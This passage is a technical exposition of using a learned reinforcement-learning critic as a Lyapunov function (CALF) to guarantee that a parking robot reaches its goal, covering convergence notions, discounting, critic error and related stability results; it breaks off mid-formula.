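# Using a learned critic as a Lyapunov function: goal-reaching guarantees for model-free reinforcement learning

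## Background: critics, Lyapunov functions and reaching a goal

Critic as Lyapunov Function (CALF) is a reinforcement learning method for machines that have to reach a target. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent improves its decisions by acting, observing the result, receiving a penalty and adjusting. Early in training, the agent acts more or less at random, so it may miss the target in run after run. On a physical machine, each of those runs takes time and sometimes damages hardware. A theorem shows that, under certain assumptions, a machine using CALF reaches its target even in the earliest runs.

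A critic is the agent's learned estimate of the cost still to come. A Lyapunov function, a tool from the theory of dynamical systems, is a quantity that keeps falling as a system approaches its target, so finding one proves that the system gets there. In *Critic as Lyapunov function (CALF)*, Osinenko, Yaremenko and colleagues (2024) proposed training the critic to behave like a Lyapunov function along the system's path. Whenever the critic fails to do so, a fallback policy takes over, using a simple controller that already reaches the goal.

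### The learning loop

The test case is a small simulated two-wheeled robot that has to park. The robot's state $s$ consists of its position $(x, y)$ and its heading $\vartheta$. Its action $a$ consists of a forward speed, at most 0.22 metres per second, and a turning rate, at most 2.84 radians per second. The parking spot is at the origin, and the robot starts at $(-1, -1)$, about 1.4 metres away. Every tenth of a second, the agent reads the state, picks an action and incurs a cost $c(s, a)$, and the robot moves to a new state. Each episode, meaning one complete run from the start, lasts 30 seconds, or 300 steps. The robot then returns to $(-1, -1)$, and the agent begins again with what it has learned.

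The cost encodes what the designer wants. For the parking robot, it is the sum of the squared distance from the spot, a small penalty on the heading, and a tall bump centred at $(-0.6, -0.5)$. The bump represents an area such as a swamp or puddle, where the robot can move at no more than 1 centimetre per second. One step costs about 2.2 at the starting pose and about 160 at the middle of the bump. The shortest route is a bad one because the straight line from the start to the parking spot passes 7 centimetres from that middle.

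A policy $\pi$ is the rule the agent uses to pick its actions. It can be a function from states to actions, or it can give each action a probability. The environment can also be random, for instance when the floor is slippery. The usual model, a Markov decision process, assumes that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and action. A policy can also depend on the time or on earlier events in the episode, for example by switching between two controllers based on past results.

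The value function of a policy gives the total cost that the policy runs up from a given state:

$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} c(s_t, a_t), \qquad s_0 = s, \quad a_t = \pi(s_t).$$

In a random environment $V^\pi$ is the expected value of this sum. Many authors also multiply the cost at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is at most 1, so that distant costs count for less. The action-value function, or Q-function, leaves the first action open:

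$$Q^\pi(s, a) = c(s, a) + V^\pi(s'),$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows $s$ under action $a$. For the parking robot, $Q^\pi$ gives the total bill for turning left now and following the policy $\pi$ from then on.

Nobody can write these functions down except in very simple systems, so the agent estimates them with a critic, typically a neural network $\hat Q^w$ with adjustable weights $w$. The critic's value at one step should equal the cost of that step plus the critic's value at the next. The agent stores the transitions it has been through and adjusts $w$ to shrink the squared difference between the two sides of this equation. The critic can be badly wrong, especially early in training and in states the agent has rarely visited.

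The actor is the part of the agent that chooses actions. It can search for the action with the lowest critic value in the current state, which is the greedy choice, or it can be a second network trained to choose such actions. Most agents also take random actions occasionally, to try ones that currently have high critic values.

Osinenko and colleagues call an agent model-free if it computes its actions without using the system's equations or a learned version of them. The Q-function makes this possible. To choose an action with $V^\pi$ alone, the agent would need a model to predict which state each action leads to. $Q^\pi$ takes the action as an argument, so the agent only has to compare its values for different actions. Some reinforcement-learning agents do learn a model (Dyna is the textbook example), and model predictive control, the standard comparison from classical engineering, uses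 the equations to simulate sequences of actions some steps ahead and picks the best one. "Model-free" describes only the agent's own computations. A designer may still use the equations to build the fallback policy, and Osinenko and colleagues derived theirs from a description of the robot's motion in polar coordinates.

Much of the literature maximises a reward, whereas control engineers minimise a cost. Switching from reward to cost flips the sign, so a reward of −5 becomes a cost of 5, and a critic that had to rise now has to fall.

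### Lyapunov functions

Once the policy is fixed, the state evolves according to $x^+ = f(x)$, where $x$ now stands for the whole state and $x^+$ for the state one step later. We want to know whether every path leads to the target. With simulation, we can check only the starting points we try. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov found a way to answer the question for all starting points at once by looking at a single step.

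Put the target at the origin and write $\lVert x \rVert$ for the distance from it. A Lyapunov function $V$ assigns a number to every state and satisfies three conditions:

$$V(x) \ge \kappa_{\text{low}}(\lVert x \rVert), \qquad V(x) \le \kappa_{\text{up}}(\lVert x \rVert), \qquad V(x^+) - V(x) \le -\alpha(\lVert x \rVert).$$

The bounds $\kappa_{\text{low}}$ and $\kappa_{\text{up}}$ belong to class $\mathcal{K}_\infty$. *Constructions of Strict Lyapunov Functions for Discrete Time and Hybrid Time-Varying Systems* defines this class as the set of continuous functions that are zero at zero, strictly increasing and unbounded, such as $r^2$. Class $\mathcal{K}$ drops the requirement of unboundedness, so it also includes functions such as $r/(1+r)$, which never exceeds 1. The function $\alpha$ in the decrease condition is continuous, zero at zero and positive everywhere else.

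A simple example is the system $x^+ = 0.5x$ on a line, with $V(x) = x^2$. Both bounds hold with $\kappa_{\text{low}}(r) = \kappa_{\text{up}}(r) = r^2$. After one step $V$ equals $0.25x^2$, a decrease of $0.75x^2$, so we can take $\alpha(r) = 0.75r^2$. If the state starts at 8, it moves to 4, 2 and 1, while $V$ goes from 64 to 16, 4 and 1. The decreases in $V$ are 48, 12 and 3. They must shrink toward zero as the state does, because $V$ starts at 64 and is never negative, so the decreases can't add up to more than 64.

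The same argument proves convergence in general. $V$ starts at $V(x_0)$ and cannot go below zero, so its decreases sum to at most $V(x_0)$. The decreases must therefore tend to zero, and so must $\alpha(\lVert x_t \rVert)$, since each decrease is at least that large. The lower bound on $V$ keeps the path within a bounded region, because $V$ would exceed $V(x_0)$ at any state too far out. Within that region, $\alpha$ is close to zero only near the target, so the state tends to the target.

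The argument needs each of these conditions. Without a minimum decrease, for example, $V$ can fall at every step while the state stays away from the target. This happens with $V(x) = x^2$ and target zero in the system on $x \ge 0$ that moves from $x$ to $(1+x)/2$ if $x$ is greater than 1, and to $x/2$ otherwise. $V$ falls at every step from any positive state, but the path from 3 runs through 2, 1.5 and 1.25 towards 1 and always stays above 1. The function $\alpha$ rules this out because it sets a minimum decrease for every distance from the target.

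Without the lower bound, the state can diverge while the function decreases. For example, let $x^+ = 2x$ and $V(x) = x^2/(1 + x^4)$. Starting from $x = 2$, the state moves to 4 and then 8, while $V$ falls from 0.235 to 0.062 and then 0.016.

The upper bound limits how far the system can stray from the target. Because $V$ never rises, the distance at any later time is at most $\kappa_{\text{low}}^{-1}(\kappa_{\text{up}}(\lVert x_0 \rVert))$, so a system that starts near the target stays near it. With quadratic bounds $C_{\text{low}} r^2$ and $C_{\text{up}} r^2$, the limit is $\sqrt{C_{\text{up}}/C_{\text{low}}}$ times the starting distance. This limit can be loose. *A novel agent with formal goal-reaching guarantees* (Yaremenko, Dobriborsci and colleagues, 2024) runs the parking task on a real robot, a TurtleBot3 Burger, with $C_{\text{low}} = 0.1$ and $C_{\text{up}} = 1{,}000$ for its critic,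 which gives a factor of 100. The bounds alone would therefore allow a robot that starts 1.4 metres from its target to move as far as 140 metres from it.

Verifying a bound on the path itself requires checking it at every future step, as *$\mathcal{KL}$ and Lyapunov Approaches for Discrete-time Peak Computation Problems* (2025) points out. A Lyapunov function avoids this because its defining conditions depend only on the dynamics. Every system that settles at its target from every start, and stays close when it starts close, has a Lyapunov function, but the function can be hard to find and to check. The decrease condition compares $V(x)$ with $V(x^+)$ at every state, and a model-free agent has no equations for computing $x^+$. It observes only the successors along the path it takes. A freshly trained critic is therefore at best a Lyapunov candidate, meaning a function that might be a Lyapunov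 function but whose decrease nobody has yet established.

### What counts as reaching the goal

No one needs a robot to stop on a mathematical point. The usual target is therefore a goal set $\mathbb{G}$, a region of states in which the task counts as done, and the distance to it is the distance to its nearest point:

$$d_{\mathbb{G}}(s) = \inf_{s' \in \mathbb{G}} \lVert s - s' \rVert.$$

In the simulated parking task, the target area has a radius of 0.2 metres, so the robot starts 1.21 metres from it, counting position only. Yaremenko and colleagues use a single pose as the target, which makes exact arrival much harder.

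Papers on this method do not all define reaching the goal in the same way. They use the conditions below, where $d_t$ is the distance to $\mathbb{G}$ at step $t$ and $d^*$ is a tolerance that the user picks.

| Notion | Condition |
|---|---|
| Convergence | $d_t \to 0$ as $t \to \infty$ |
| Zero as a limit point | $\liminf_{t \to \infty} d_t = 0$ |
| Uniform convergence | $d_t \le \beta(d_0, t)$ for all starts and all $t$, with one function $\beta$ of class $\mathcal{KL}$ |
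| Convergence of the expected distance | $\mathbb{E}[d_t] \to 0$ as $t \to \infty$ |
| Finite hitting time | $d_t \le d^*$ at some step $t$ |
| Finite settling time | $d_k \le d^*$ at every step $k$ from some step $t$ onwards |

The first CALF paper uses the notion of convergence, and Osinenko and colleagues call a policy that achieves it from every start a stabiliser. Convergence concerns behaviour as time goes to infinity. For example, if a robot starts 1 metre from the edge of the target disc and halves the gap at every step, the gap tends to zero but the robot never enters the disc. This hardly matters in practice, since after seven steps the robot is within a centimetre of the edge and stays there. It matters more that convergence sets no deadline. A robot that first wanders for a week still converges, and no 30-second episode can confirm or refute the property.

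Two papers from 2024 prove something weaker than their notation suggests. Yaremenko and colleagues, and Osinenko, Yaremenko and colleagues (2024), in *An agent design with goal reaching guarantees for enhancement of learning*, use the ordinary arrow for convergence but define it to mean only that zero is a limit point of the distance. The robot must come arbitrarily close to the goal again and again, but it does not have to stay there. A robot that drives endless laps through the parking spot satisfies this condition without converging. Yaremenko and colleagues promise "stable goal reaching" in their abstract, which is more than a definition that allows this behaviour can guarantee. The 2026 papers return to the ordinary limit. Bolychev, Malaniya and colleagues (2026), in *An Agency-Transferring Model-Free Policy Enhancement Technique*, write it out, and Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko (2026),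 in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*, add that their definition is intentionally asymptotic and does not guarantee entry in finite time.

All four papers that allow for a random environment require the event in question to occur with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$ from every starting state, where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated probability of failure. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.05 means that at least 95 per cent of runs succeed, wherever they begin. Whether a failure probability above zero can hold from every start at once depends on the assumptions of the theorem.

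Malaniya and colleagues define the hitting time as the first step at which the distance is within the tolerance $d^*$, and the settling time as the first step after which the distance never exceeds $d^*$. A robot that arrives too fast, skids through the disc and comes back might have a hitting time of 7 seconds and a settling time of 12. The robot on the circuit has a finite hitting time and an infinite settling time. A robot that crosses the parking spot once and drives off for good also has a finite hitting time, but it fails even the limit-point condition. Convergence means that the settling time is finite for every positive tolerance.

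The distinction affects how one reads experiments. Yaremenko and colleagues, for instance, plot the cost within an episode only until the robot arrives. The curve therefore shows the hitting time, but not whether the robot stays at the goal or passes through it.

Uniform convergence also requires a single function $\beta(d, t)$ that bounds the distance to the goal after $t$ steps for every path starting at distance $d$. This function must belong to class $\mathcal{KL}$, which means that it is of class $\mathcal{K}$ in $d$ for each fixed $t$ and decreases to zero as $t$ grows for each fixed $d$. For the system $x^+ = 0.5x$ with the origin as its goal, $\beta(d, t) = d \cdot 0.5^t$ is such a bound, and it holds with equality. Every path that starts within 8 units of the origin is therefore within 1 unit after three steps.

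Ordinary convergence can hold even when no single time bound covers every starting state. Suppose robots all start 1 metre from the goal and have to turn round before they drive. At every step, each robot doubles the angle between its heading and the direction pointing straight away from the goal, until it has turned round. A robot that starts 0.001 radians off that direction needs 12 doublings, and one that starts a millionth of a radian off needs 22. Doubling can't turn a robot that starts with an angle of exactly zero, so a special rule turns it. Every robot eventually parks, but at any time $t$ some are still 1 metre from the goal. Since $\beta(1, t)$ has to bound the distance for all of them, it can never drop below 1 and so can't tend to zero.

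The condition also forbids a robot that starts inside the goal set from leaving it, because $d_0$ is zero there and so $\beta(0, t)$ is zero at all times. A robot that starts parked, pulls out to straighten its wheels and parks again converges but breaks the $\mathcal{KL}$ bound. Osinenko and colleagues relax this in the first CALF paper, where a uniform stabiliser may overshoot by a fixed amount even from inside the goal, as long as the overshoot and the arrival times stay under common bounds for all starts in a bounded region.

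Malaniya and colleagues base part of their analysis on a fallback policy whose expected distance to the goal stays below a $\mathcal{KL}$ function. An expected distance that tends to zero neither implies convergence along each path nor follows from it. For example, suppose a robot starts 1 metre from its goal and a fair coin is tossed at each step. Tails puts the robot in the goal permanently, and heads doubles its distance. The robot reaches the goal with probability 1, but its expected distance stays at 1 metre, because after $n$ tosses it is $2^n$ metres away with probability $2^{-n}$ and in the goal otherwise.

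That example needs unlimited space. If the distance is bounded by $\bar s$ and the path converges with probability at least $1 - \eta$, then the expected distance ends up no larger than $\bar s \eta$. Osinenko and colleagues derive a bound of this form in their agent-design paper, for a fallback policy that keeps the distance bounded. If a robot in a hall cannot get more than 10 metres away and fails with probability 5 per cent, its average distance over many runs ends up at most half a metre. An average of half a metre may mean that 95 runs in 100 end in the parking spot and the other five end at the far wall.

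In the opposite direction, a robot's expected distance from the goal can tend to zero while its actual distance does not converge. Suppose a parked robot pulls out by 1 centimetre for one step with probability $1/t$ at each step $t$, independently each time. Its expected distance is $1/t$ centimetres, which tends to zero. But the probabilities $1/t$ add up to infinity, so by a standard result of probability theory the robot pulls out infinitely often with probability 1. Its distance therefore does not converge, although zero remains a limit point. The agent-design paper by Osinenko and colleagues has a corollary that a policy that reaches the goal on average also reaches it with probability 1. As this example shows, the corollary would be false for the ordinary limit, but it is correct for their limit-point definition. For their result on settling times, Malaniya and colleagues also require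 the bounds on the expected distance to have a finite sum over time, a condition this robot does not meet.

### Reaching the goal and avoiding hazards

All of these conditions concern where the path ends up, whereas a constraint applies to every point along it. In *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, Kushwaha and Biron (2026) start with a constraint, calling a system safe if it never enters a designated unsafe set from its permitted starting states. They then widen the definition to include Lyapunov stability. Lyapunov functions certify that a system tends to its target, and barrier functions certify that it stays within the permitted region.

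Neither property implies the other. In the TurtleBot experiment, the slow zone is a disc 20 centimetres across, centred on the straight line from the start to the target, and the robot's speed inside it is limited to 1 centimetre per second. A robot that drives straight through takes 20 seconds to cross the disc and, at full speed elsewhere, about 26 seconds for the whole trip. It still reaches its goal under every definition in the table. If the disc were a stairwell, the robot would not arrive, and the theorem's assumptions would also fail. The difficult cases are hazards that the robot can cross but should avoid, such as a flower bed, a wet floor or a corridor in use. The cost function penalises such a crossing but does not forbid it. The fallback controller in the first CALF paper, whose formula contains no term for the hazard, drove into the high-cost spot and still parked at the target.

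However, a robot that never moves will keep satisfying every constraint it satisfied at the start without ever parking. Kushwaha and Biron list deadlock among the open problems of methods that enforce constraints by filtering the agent's actions. The filter blocks each step towards an obstacle and the agent proposes no way around it, so the robot stands still without violating any constraint.

Yaremenko and colleagues call goal reaching "a crucial part of safety, as seen generally". This is partly right, since a vehicle that fails to reach its charging point or a drone that does not come back to land is a hazard, and an agent that learns on real equipment can do damage by wandering indefinitely. But this use of "safety" leaves out whatever happens on the way, including collisions, excessive speeds and entry into forbidden zones. They also count it as an advantage that CALF leaves every combination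 of state and action open to exploration. That helps learning, but the purpose of a constraint is to rule some of those combinations out.

The later papers distinguish more explicitly between reaching a goal and staying safe. Bolychev and colleagues write that their method neither imposes safety constraints nor guarantees that the system will satisfy any, and Malaniya and colleagues write that theirs does not detect or prevent violations of limits on states or inputs. An engineer who needs to keep the robot out of the flower bed has to use another method to do so.

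## When a value function is a Lyapunov function

CALF trains the critic to behave like a Lyapunov function because an exact value function often is one. The total cost still to come is a natural candidate, since the agent incurs part of it at every step. Whether that total keeps falling until the agent reaches the target depends on the cost function, the discount factor, the policy controlling the agent and, for a learned critic, the size of its errors.

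### The value-decrease identity

Let $V$ be the undiscounted value function of a policy $\pi$, and let $x^+$ be the state that follows $x$ under $\pi$. The bill from $x$ consists of the cost of the current step and the bill from $x^+$:

$$V(x) = c(x, \pi(x)) + V(x^+), \qquad \text{so} \qquad V(x^+) - V(x) = -c(x, \pi(x)).$$

The value falls at each step by the cost of that step. If the remaining steps cost 5, 3 and 1, the value goes from 9 to 4, then 1, then 0. In a random environment, the expected value at the next step equals the current value minus the cost of the current step.

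Suppose that every action in state $x$ has a cost of at least $\alpha(\lVert x \rVert)$, with $\alpha$ of class $\mathcal{K}_\infty$. Then $V$ satisfies the decrease condition. It also satisfies the lower bound, because the total cost includes at least the cost of the first step. The upper bound is a separate requirement that the total cost be small when the starting state is close to the target.

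In *Critic as Lyapunov function (CALF)*, Osinenko and colleagues write the identity for the optimal policy as $Q^*_{t+1} - Q^*_t = -c^*_t$. They conclude that $Q^*$ is a Lyapunov function for the system under that policy, provided the cost is continuous, positive outside the goal set and unbounded as the distance grows. The derivation does not use optimality, so it works for any policy with finite total cost, as long as $V$ is the value function of the policy controlling the system.

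Assuming that $V$ is finite is a strong assumption, because a path can converge to the target and still have infinite total cost. For example, if the cost is squared distance, a path whose distance from the target is $1/\sqrt{t}$ after $t$ steps has total cost $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$, which is infinite. The total is also infinite for a robot that still incurs a small cost at every step after it has parked. Conversely, if every step costs at least $\alpha(\lVert x \rVert)$, a finite total cost implies convergence, by the same argument as for Lyapunov functions. Under such a cost, $V$ is finite only if some policy already takes the machine to its target, so nobody can use $V$ to find out whether the machine can reach the target at all.

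The cost must also be positive away from the target. *Stabilization of strictly dissipative discrete time systems with discounted optimal control* (Gaitsgory, Grüne and colleagues, 2017) discusses the system $x^+ = 2x + u$ with cost $u^2$, where $u$ is the action. Choosing $u = 0$ at every step has zero cost, so it is optimal. $V$ is then zero everywhere, and the state doubles at every step.

Finally, the identity holds only while the agent follows the policy that $V$ describes. If it takes some other action $a$ in state $x$, the definition of the Q-function gives

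$$V^*(x') - V^*(x) = -c(x, a) + \big[Q^*(x, a) - V^*(x)\big],$$

where $x'$ is the state that $a$ leads to. The bracket is the extra cost of taking $a$ now and behaving optimally afterwards. It is zero for the best action and positive for a worse one. The optimal value therefore still falls under a mediocre action, as long as the extra cost is smaller than the cost of the step itself. Under a random exploratory action it may well rise.

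### What discounting changes

With a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, the value satisfies $V(x) = c(x, \pi(x)) + \gamma V(x^+)$. Solving for $V(x^+)$ and subtracting $V(x)$ gives

$$V(x^+) - V(x) = \frac{(1-\gamma)\,V(x) - c(x, \pi(x))}{\gamma}.$$

The value now falls only if the current cost exceeds $(1-\gamma)V(x)$, which is a weighted average of the current and all later costs because the weights $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ add up to 1. A discounted value therefore rises whenever the current cost is below the weighted average of the later costs.

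A discounted value function can fail to be a Lyapunov function even when the policy reaches the goal, because the value may not decrease at every step. If a path reaches the goal in three steps with costs of 1, 1 and 10, its undiscounted values are 12, 11, 10 and 0. With $\gamma = 0.5$ they are 4, 6, 10 and 0, so the value rises twice on the way to the goal. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the value stays at 10 until the last step. The same problem arises for a robot that has to cross the edge of a high-cost area to reach its parking spot.

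Here discounting spoils only the certificate, since the path is the same in each case. It can also spoil the policy. Consider $x^+ = 2x + u$ again, this time with cost $x^2 + u^2$, so that the cost is positive everywhere except at the target. Try $V(x) = p x^2$. The best action minimises $x^2 + u^2 + \gamma p (2x + u)^2$, and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$u = -\frac{2\gamma p}{1 + \gamma p}\,x, \qquad x^+ = \frac{2}{1 + \gamma p}\,x.$$

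Substituting this action back shows that $p$ is the positive root of $\gamma p^2 + (1 - 5\gamma)p - 1 = 0$. The table lists the solution for four discount factors, with the middle three columns in multiples of $x^2$.

| $\gamma$ | $V(x)$ | Cost of the step | $(1-\gamma)V(x)$ | $x^+ / x$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.236 | 3.618 | 0 | 0.382 |
| 0.5 | 3.562 | 2.640 | 1.781 | 0.719 |
| 1/3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
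| 0.2 | 2.236 | 1.382 | 1.789 | 1.382 |

Without discounting, the optimal controller shrinks the state to 38 per cent of its size at every step. At $\gamma = 0.2$, the optimal controller lets the state grow by 38 per cent per step, so after ten steps it is about 25 times as large as at the start. The total discounted cost is still finite, because the cost grows by a factor of 1.91 per step while the discount shrinks it by a factor of 5. Sending the state to zero in a single step, with $u = -2x$, would cost $5x^2$, more than twice as much as letting it grow.

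The threshold is $\gamma = 1/3$, where the state's magnitude stays constant. For smaller $\gamma$, even a perfectly trained critic describes a policy that never reaches the target. At $\gamma = 0.2$, for example, the critic's value rises along the trajectory.

### How close to 1 the discount factor must be

Gaitsgory and colleagues point out, however, that discounting makes the equations for the optimal value easier to solve numerically. *Policy iteration* (2022) notes that stability requires a $\gamma$ close to 1, but known guarantees on how close a computed policy comes to the optimum become useless as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

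The simplest sufficient condition in the paper by Gaitsgory and colleagues compares the value with the cheapest possible cost of the current step. They assume

$$V(x) \le C \min_u c(x, u) \quad \text{with} \quad C < \frac{1}{1-\gamma}.$$

The current cost is then at least $V(x)/C$, which is more than $(1-\gamma)V(x)$, so the value falls by at least a fixed proportion at every step and the state converges to the target. If the bound holds only between an inner and an outer distance from the target, the state still ends up near the target but may not converge to it.

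An engineer can check the condition without knowing the optimal policy. Suppose some controller keeps the cost at step $k$ below $K\sigma^k$ times the cheapest cost of the first step, for every start. Summing the discounted costs gives $C = K/(1 - \gamma\sigma)$, and the condition becomes

$$\gamma > \frac{K - 1}{K - \sigma}.$$

With $K = 2$ and costs that shrink by 10 per cent per step ($\sigma = 0.9$), $\gamma$ has to exceed 0.91. If the same machine made decisions ten times as often, its costs would shrink by only about 1 per cent per step and the threshold would rise to about 0.99. A discount factor that is high enough for one sampling rate can therefore be too low for a faster one. In continuous time, a discount rate replaces $\gamma$. *Stabilization with discounted optimal control* (Gaitsgory, Grüne and Thatcher, 2015) proves the corresponding result, which requires the running cost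 to be at least a constant times the value, with that constant greater than the discount rate.

These conditions are stricter than necessary. In the one-dimensional example above, the comparison with the lowest cost requires $\gamma > 3/4$, although any $\gamma$ above $1/3$ works. The difference arises because the comparison ignores the cost of the controller's own action. Gaitsgory and colleagues show in the 2017 paper that $V(x) \le C\,c(x, \pi^*(x))$, which uses the cost of the optimal action, is also sufficient, and this condition gives exactly $1/3$. They add that this condition is almost necessary for $V$ to be a Lyapunov function, but that the system can reach its target even when $V$ is not one.

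In their two-dimensional example, the cautious condition holds for $\gamma$ above 0.846, but $V$ falls everywhere for $\gamma$ above about 0.334, and the state converges under the optimal controller for $\gamma$ above about 0.311. Between about 0.311 and 0.334, the state converges even though $V$ rises at some points.

*Discounted LQR* (de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues, 2025), which studies linear systems with quadratic costs, gives an example with a much wider gap. Its two-dimensional system settles slowly at the target without control. The optimal controller destabilises the system for $\gamma$ between 0.02 and 0.12 and stabilises it for every other $\gamma$, so a higher discount factor is not always safer.

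| Example | $V$ falls at every state for | Optimal controller reaches the target for |
|---|---|---|
| $x^+ = 2x + u$, cost $x^2 + u^2$ | $\gamma > 1/3$ | $\gamma > 1/3$ |
| Gaitsgory and colleagues, two-dimensional | $\gamma$ above about 0.334 | $\gamma$ above about 0.311 |
| de Brusse and colleagues, two-dimensional | $\gamma \ge 0.97$ | all $\gamma$ except 0.02 to 0.12 |

At $\gamma = 0.9$, a test that requires the critic to decrease along trajectories would reject the exact value function of the last system, although its controller works. De Brusse and colleagues prove that the optimal controller stabilises a linear system if and only if $\gamma V$ plus some quadratic term is a Lyapunov function. For discount factors at which the optimal controller fails, they also show how to compute a nearby controller that stabilises the system with little loss of performance. Their quadratic term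 may be negative in some directions, which earlier constructions did not allow. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (2025) starts from one of those earlier constructions, in which adding the term to the discounted value gives a Lyapunov function only if $\gamma$ is large enough.

For nonlinear systems the standard result is weaker. Postoyan, Busoniu and colleagues (2017), in *Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Optimal Control with Discounted Cost*, prove semiglobal practical stability. This means that for any starting region, however large, and any neighbourhood of the target, however small, all optimal paths from the region end up in the neighbourhood if $\gamma$ is close enough to 1. For a fixed $\gamma$, a path may not converge to the target itself, though they prove that it does under stronger assumptions.

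Their theorem also covers costs that vanish at some states away from the target, for instance when a designer penalises a cart's position but not its speed. A cart that races through the target position incurs no cost at that instant, so $V$ does not fall. Postoyan and colleagues require a second function $W$ that detects such states. In a simple form of the requirement, $W$ may rise by at most the current cost, minus an amount that grows with the distance from the target:

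$$W(x^+) - W(x) \le -\alpha_W(\lVert x \rVert) + c(x, u).$$

Without discounting, $V$ falls by $c$ at each step, and the sum $V + W$ falls by at least $\alpha_W(\lVert x \rVert)$. Discounting adds a term of at most $\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}V(x)$ to the change. If $\alpha_W$ shrinks faster than $V$ near the target, this bound exceeds $\alpha_W(\lVert x \rVert)$ there, however close $\gamma$ is to 1. The sum is then no longer guaranteed to fall, so the path may stop short of the target.

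Gaitsgory and colleagues take another approach to costs that are not always positive away from the target. They add $\lambda(x) - \gamma\lambda(x^+)$ to the cost of each step, where $\lambda$ is a bounded function of the state. In the discounted sum, all these terms cancel except $\lambda(x_0)$, which depends only on the starting state, so the same actions remain optimal. If the new cost is positive away from the target, the earlier theorem applies to it. This works for the cost $u^2$ when the state must stay between −1 and 1, which rules out doing nothing. The optimal controller then multiplies the state by $1/(2\gamma)$ at each step and converges for $\gamma$ above 0.5. The method also works for a simulated chemical reactor whose controller maximises the output of one substance, so the cost is negative. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the reactor settles within about 0.001 of its best operating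 point, but at 0.9 and 0.8 it visibly misses that point. *A New Dissipativity Condition for Asymptotic Stability of Discounted Economic MPC* (2021) gives a stricter condition of this kind under which the system converges exactly.

Work on random systems has reached similar conditions. Moldenhauer, Nešić and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Recurrence of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Stochastic Optimal Control with Discounted Cost*, prove recurrence, which means that paths keep returning to a neighbourhood of the target but may leave it in between. The discount factor is again the tuning parameter. *Trajectory-Regularized Stochastic Optimal Control via KL Divergence* (2026) treats systems constantly disturbed by random noise. If $\rho$ is the discount rate and the running cost is at least $(\rho + \eta)V(x) - d$ for some $\eta > 0$ and $d \ge 0$, then the expected rate of change of $V$ is at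 most $-\eta V(x) + d$. The value therefore falls on average wherever it exceeds $d/\eta$, but below that level it may rise.

### What approximation does to the decrease

All of these results concern exact value functions, whereas a critic is an estimate. Suppose the critic $\hat V$ differs from the undiscounted optimal value by at most $e$ at every state, and the agent follows the optimal policy. In the worst case the critic is too high by $e$ at the next state and too low by $e$ at the current one, so

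$$\hat V(x^+) - \hat V(x) \le V^*(x^+) - V^*(x) + 2e = -c + 2e.$$

The critic is guaranteed to decrease only where the cost exceeds $2e$. The cost tends to zero at the target, so for any $e > 0$ the guarantee fails near the target.

A learning agent does not know the optimal policy, but the same bound holds if it acts greedily on an estimated Q-function with error at most $e$. Let $\hat a$ be the greedy action in state $x$, $x'$ the state it leads to, and $\hat V(x) = \hat Q(x, \hat a)$ the critic's value there. Then

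$$V^*(x') = Q^*(x, \hat a) - c(x, \hat a) \le \hat V(x) + e - c(x, \hat a).$$

At $x'$ the critic exceeds the true value by at most another $e$, so the critic's value again changes by at most $2e - c$ from $x$ to $x'$. With both discounting and critic error, the cost must exceed $(1-\gamma)\hat V(x) + (1+\gamma)e$ to guarantee that the critic decreases.

These requirements are strict for the parking robot. Driving straight from the start at full speed gives a total cost of about 44 from squared distance alone. If the critic's error is at most 0.5, just over 1 per cent of that total, its value is certain to decrease only where the step cost exceeds 1. Ignoring the heading and the bump, that means more than a metre from the spot, and the robot starts at 1.4 metres. To guarantee a decrease up to the edge of the 0.2-metre target area, where the step cost is 0.04, the error would have to stay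 below 0.02, about one two-thousandth of the starting value.

The bound describes the worst case. A critic that is too high by the same amount everywhere falls by exactly as much as the true value at each step, because only the difference between the errors at successive states matters. Errors that shrink as the state approaches the target also do less harm. If the critic is off by at most a proportion $\eta$ of the true value, then under the optimal policy it falls wherever $2\eta V^*(x) < (1+\eta)\,c$. In the one-dimensional example without discounting, $c$ is 85 per cent of $V^*(x)$ at each step, so the critic may be off by as much as 74 per cent. At the robot's starting point, $c$ is less than 5 per cent of $V^*(x)$, and the critic may be off by only about 2 per cent.

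Postoyan, Granzotto and colleagues (2019), in *Stability guarantees for nonlinear discrete-time systems controlled by approximate value iteration*, analyse these errors for value iteration, which computes the optimal value by repeatedly applying the equation for it. They allow for a function class too small to represent the true value, inexact minimisation over actions and stopping the iteration too early. In general they prove only that the state ends up in a neighbourhood of the target. A designer can shrink this neighbourhood by reducing the errors and raising $\gamma$. Gaitsgory, Grüne and Thatcher likewise find that if their controller cannot reduce an error below some level, the value ends up in an interval whose width is proportional to that level.

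Postoyan and colleagues recover convergence to the target if the errors vanish there. In the simplest case they measure everything against a function $\sigma(x)$, such as the squared distance. The cost is at least $a_W\sigma(x)$, the approximate value is at most $a_V\sigma(x)$, and one more round of value iteration would raise that value by at most $\delta\sigma(x)$. The condition for convergence is then

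$$\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}(a_V + \delta) + \delta < a_W.$$

Discounting and approximation error both reduce the same stability margin, so a larger error requires a discount factor closer to 1. In the one-dimensional example with $\sigma(x) = x^2$, $a_W = 1$ and $a_V = 4.236$, the guarantee requires $\gamma > 0.81$ without approximation error and $\gamma > 0.83$ with $\delta = 0.1$. At $\delta = 1$, no discount factor is high enough. The true threshold without errors is $1/3$, and Postoyan and colleagues expect such bounds to be conservative. They recommend using the results qualitatively when precise constants are unavailable.

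For a neural network, the constants usually cannot be determined. A designer can measure the critic's error on its training data, but cannot know in advance how closely a given network can approximate an unknown value function.

### A stability proof that failed

One group of researchers tried to get round this problem by adding a correction to the actor. In 2015 Vamvoudakis, Miranda and Hespanha published an actor-critic scheme for continuous-time systems of the form $\dot x = f(x) + g(x)u$, where $\dot x$ is the rate of change of the state. Critic and actor learn while the system runs, without pre-training. To the actor's output the scheme adds a "robustifying term",

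$$-K\frac{\lVert x \rVert^2}{A + \lVert x \rVert^2},$$

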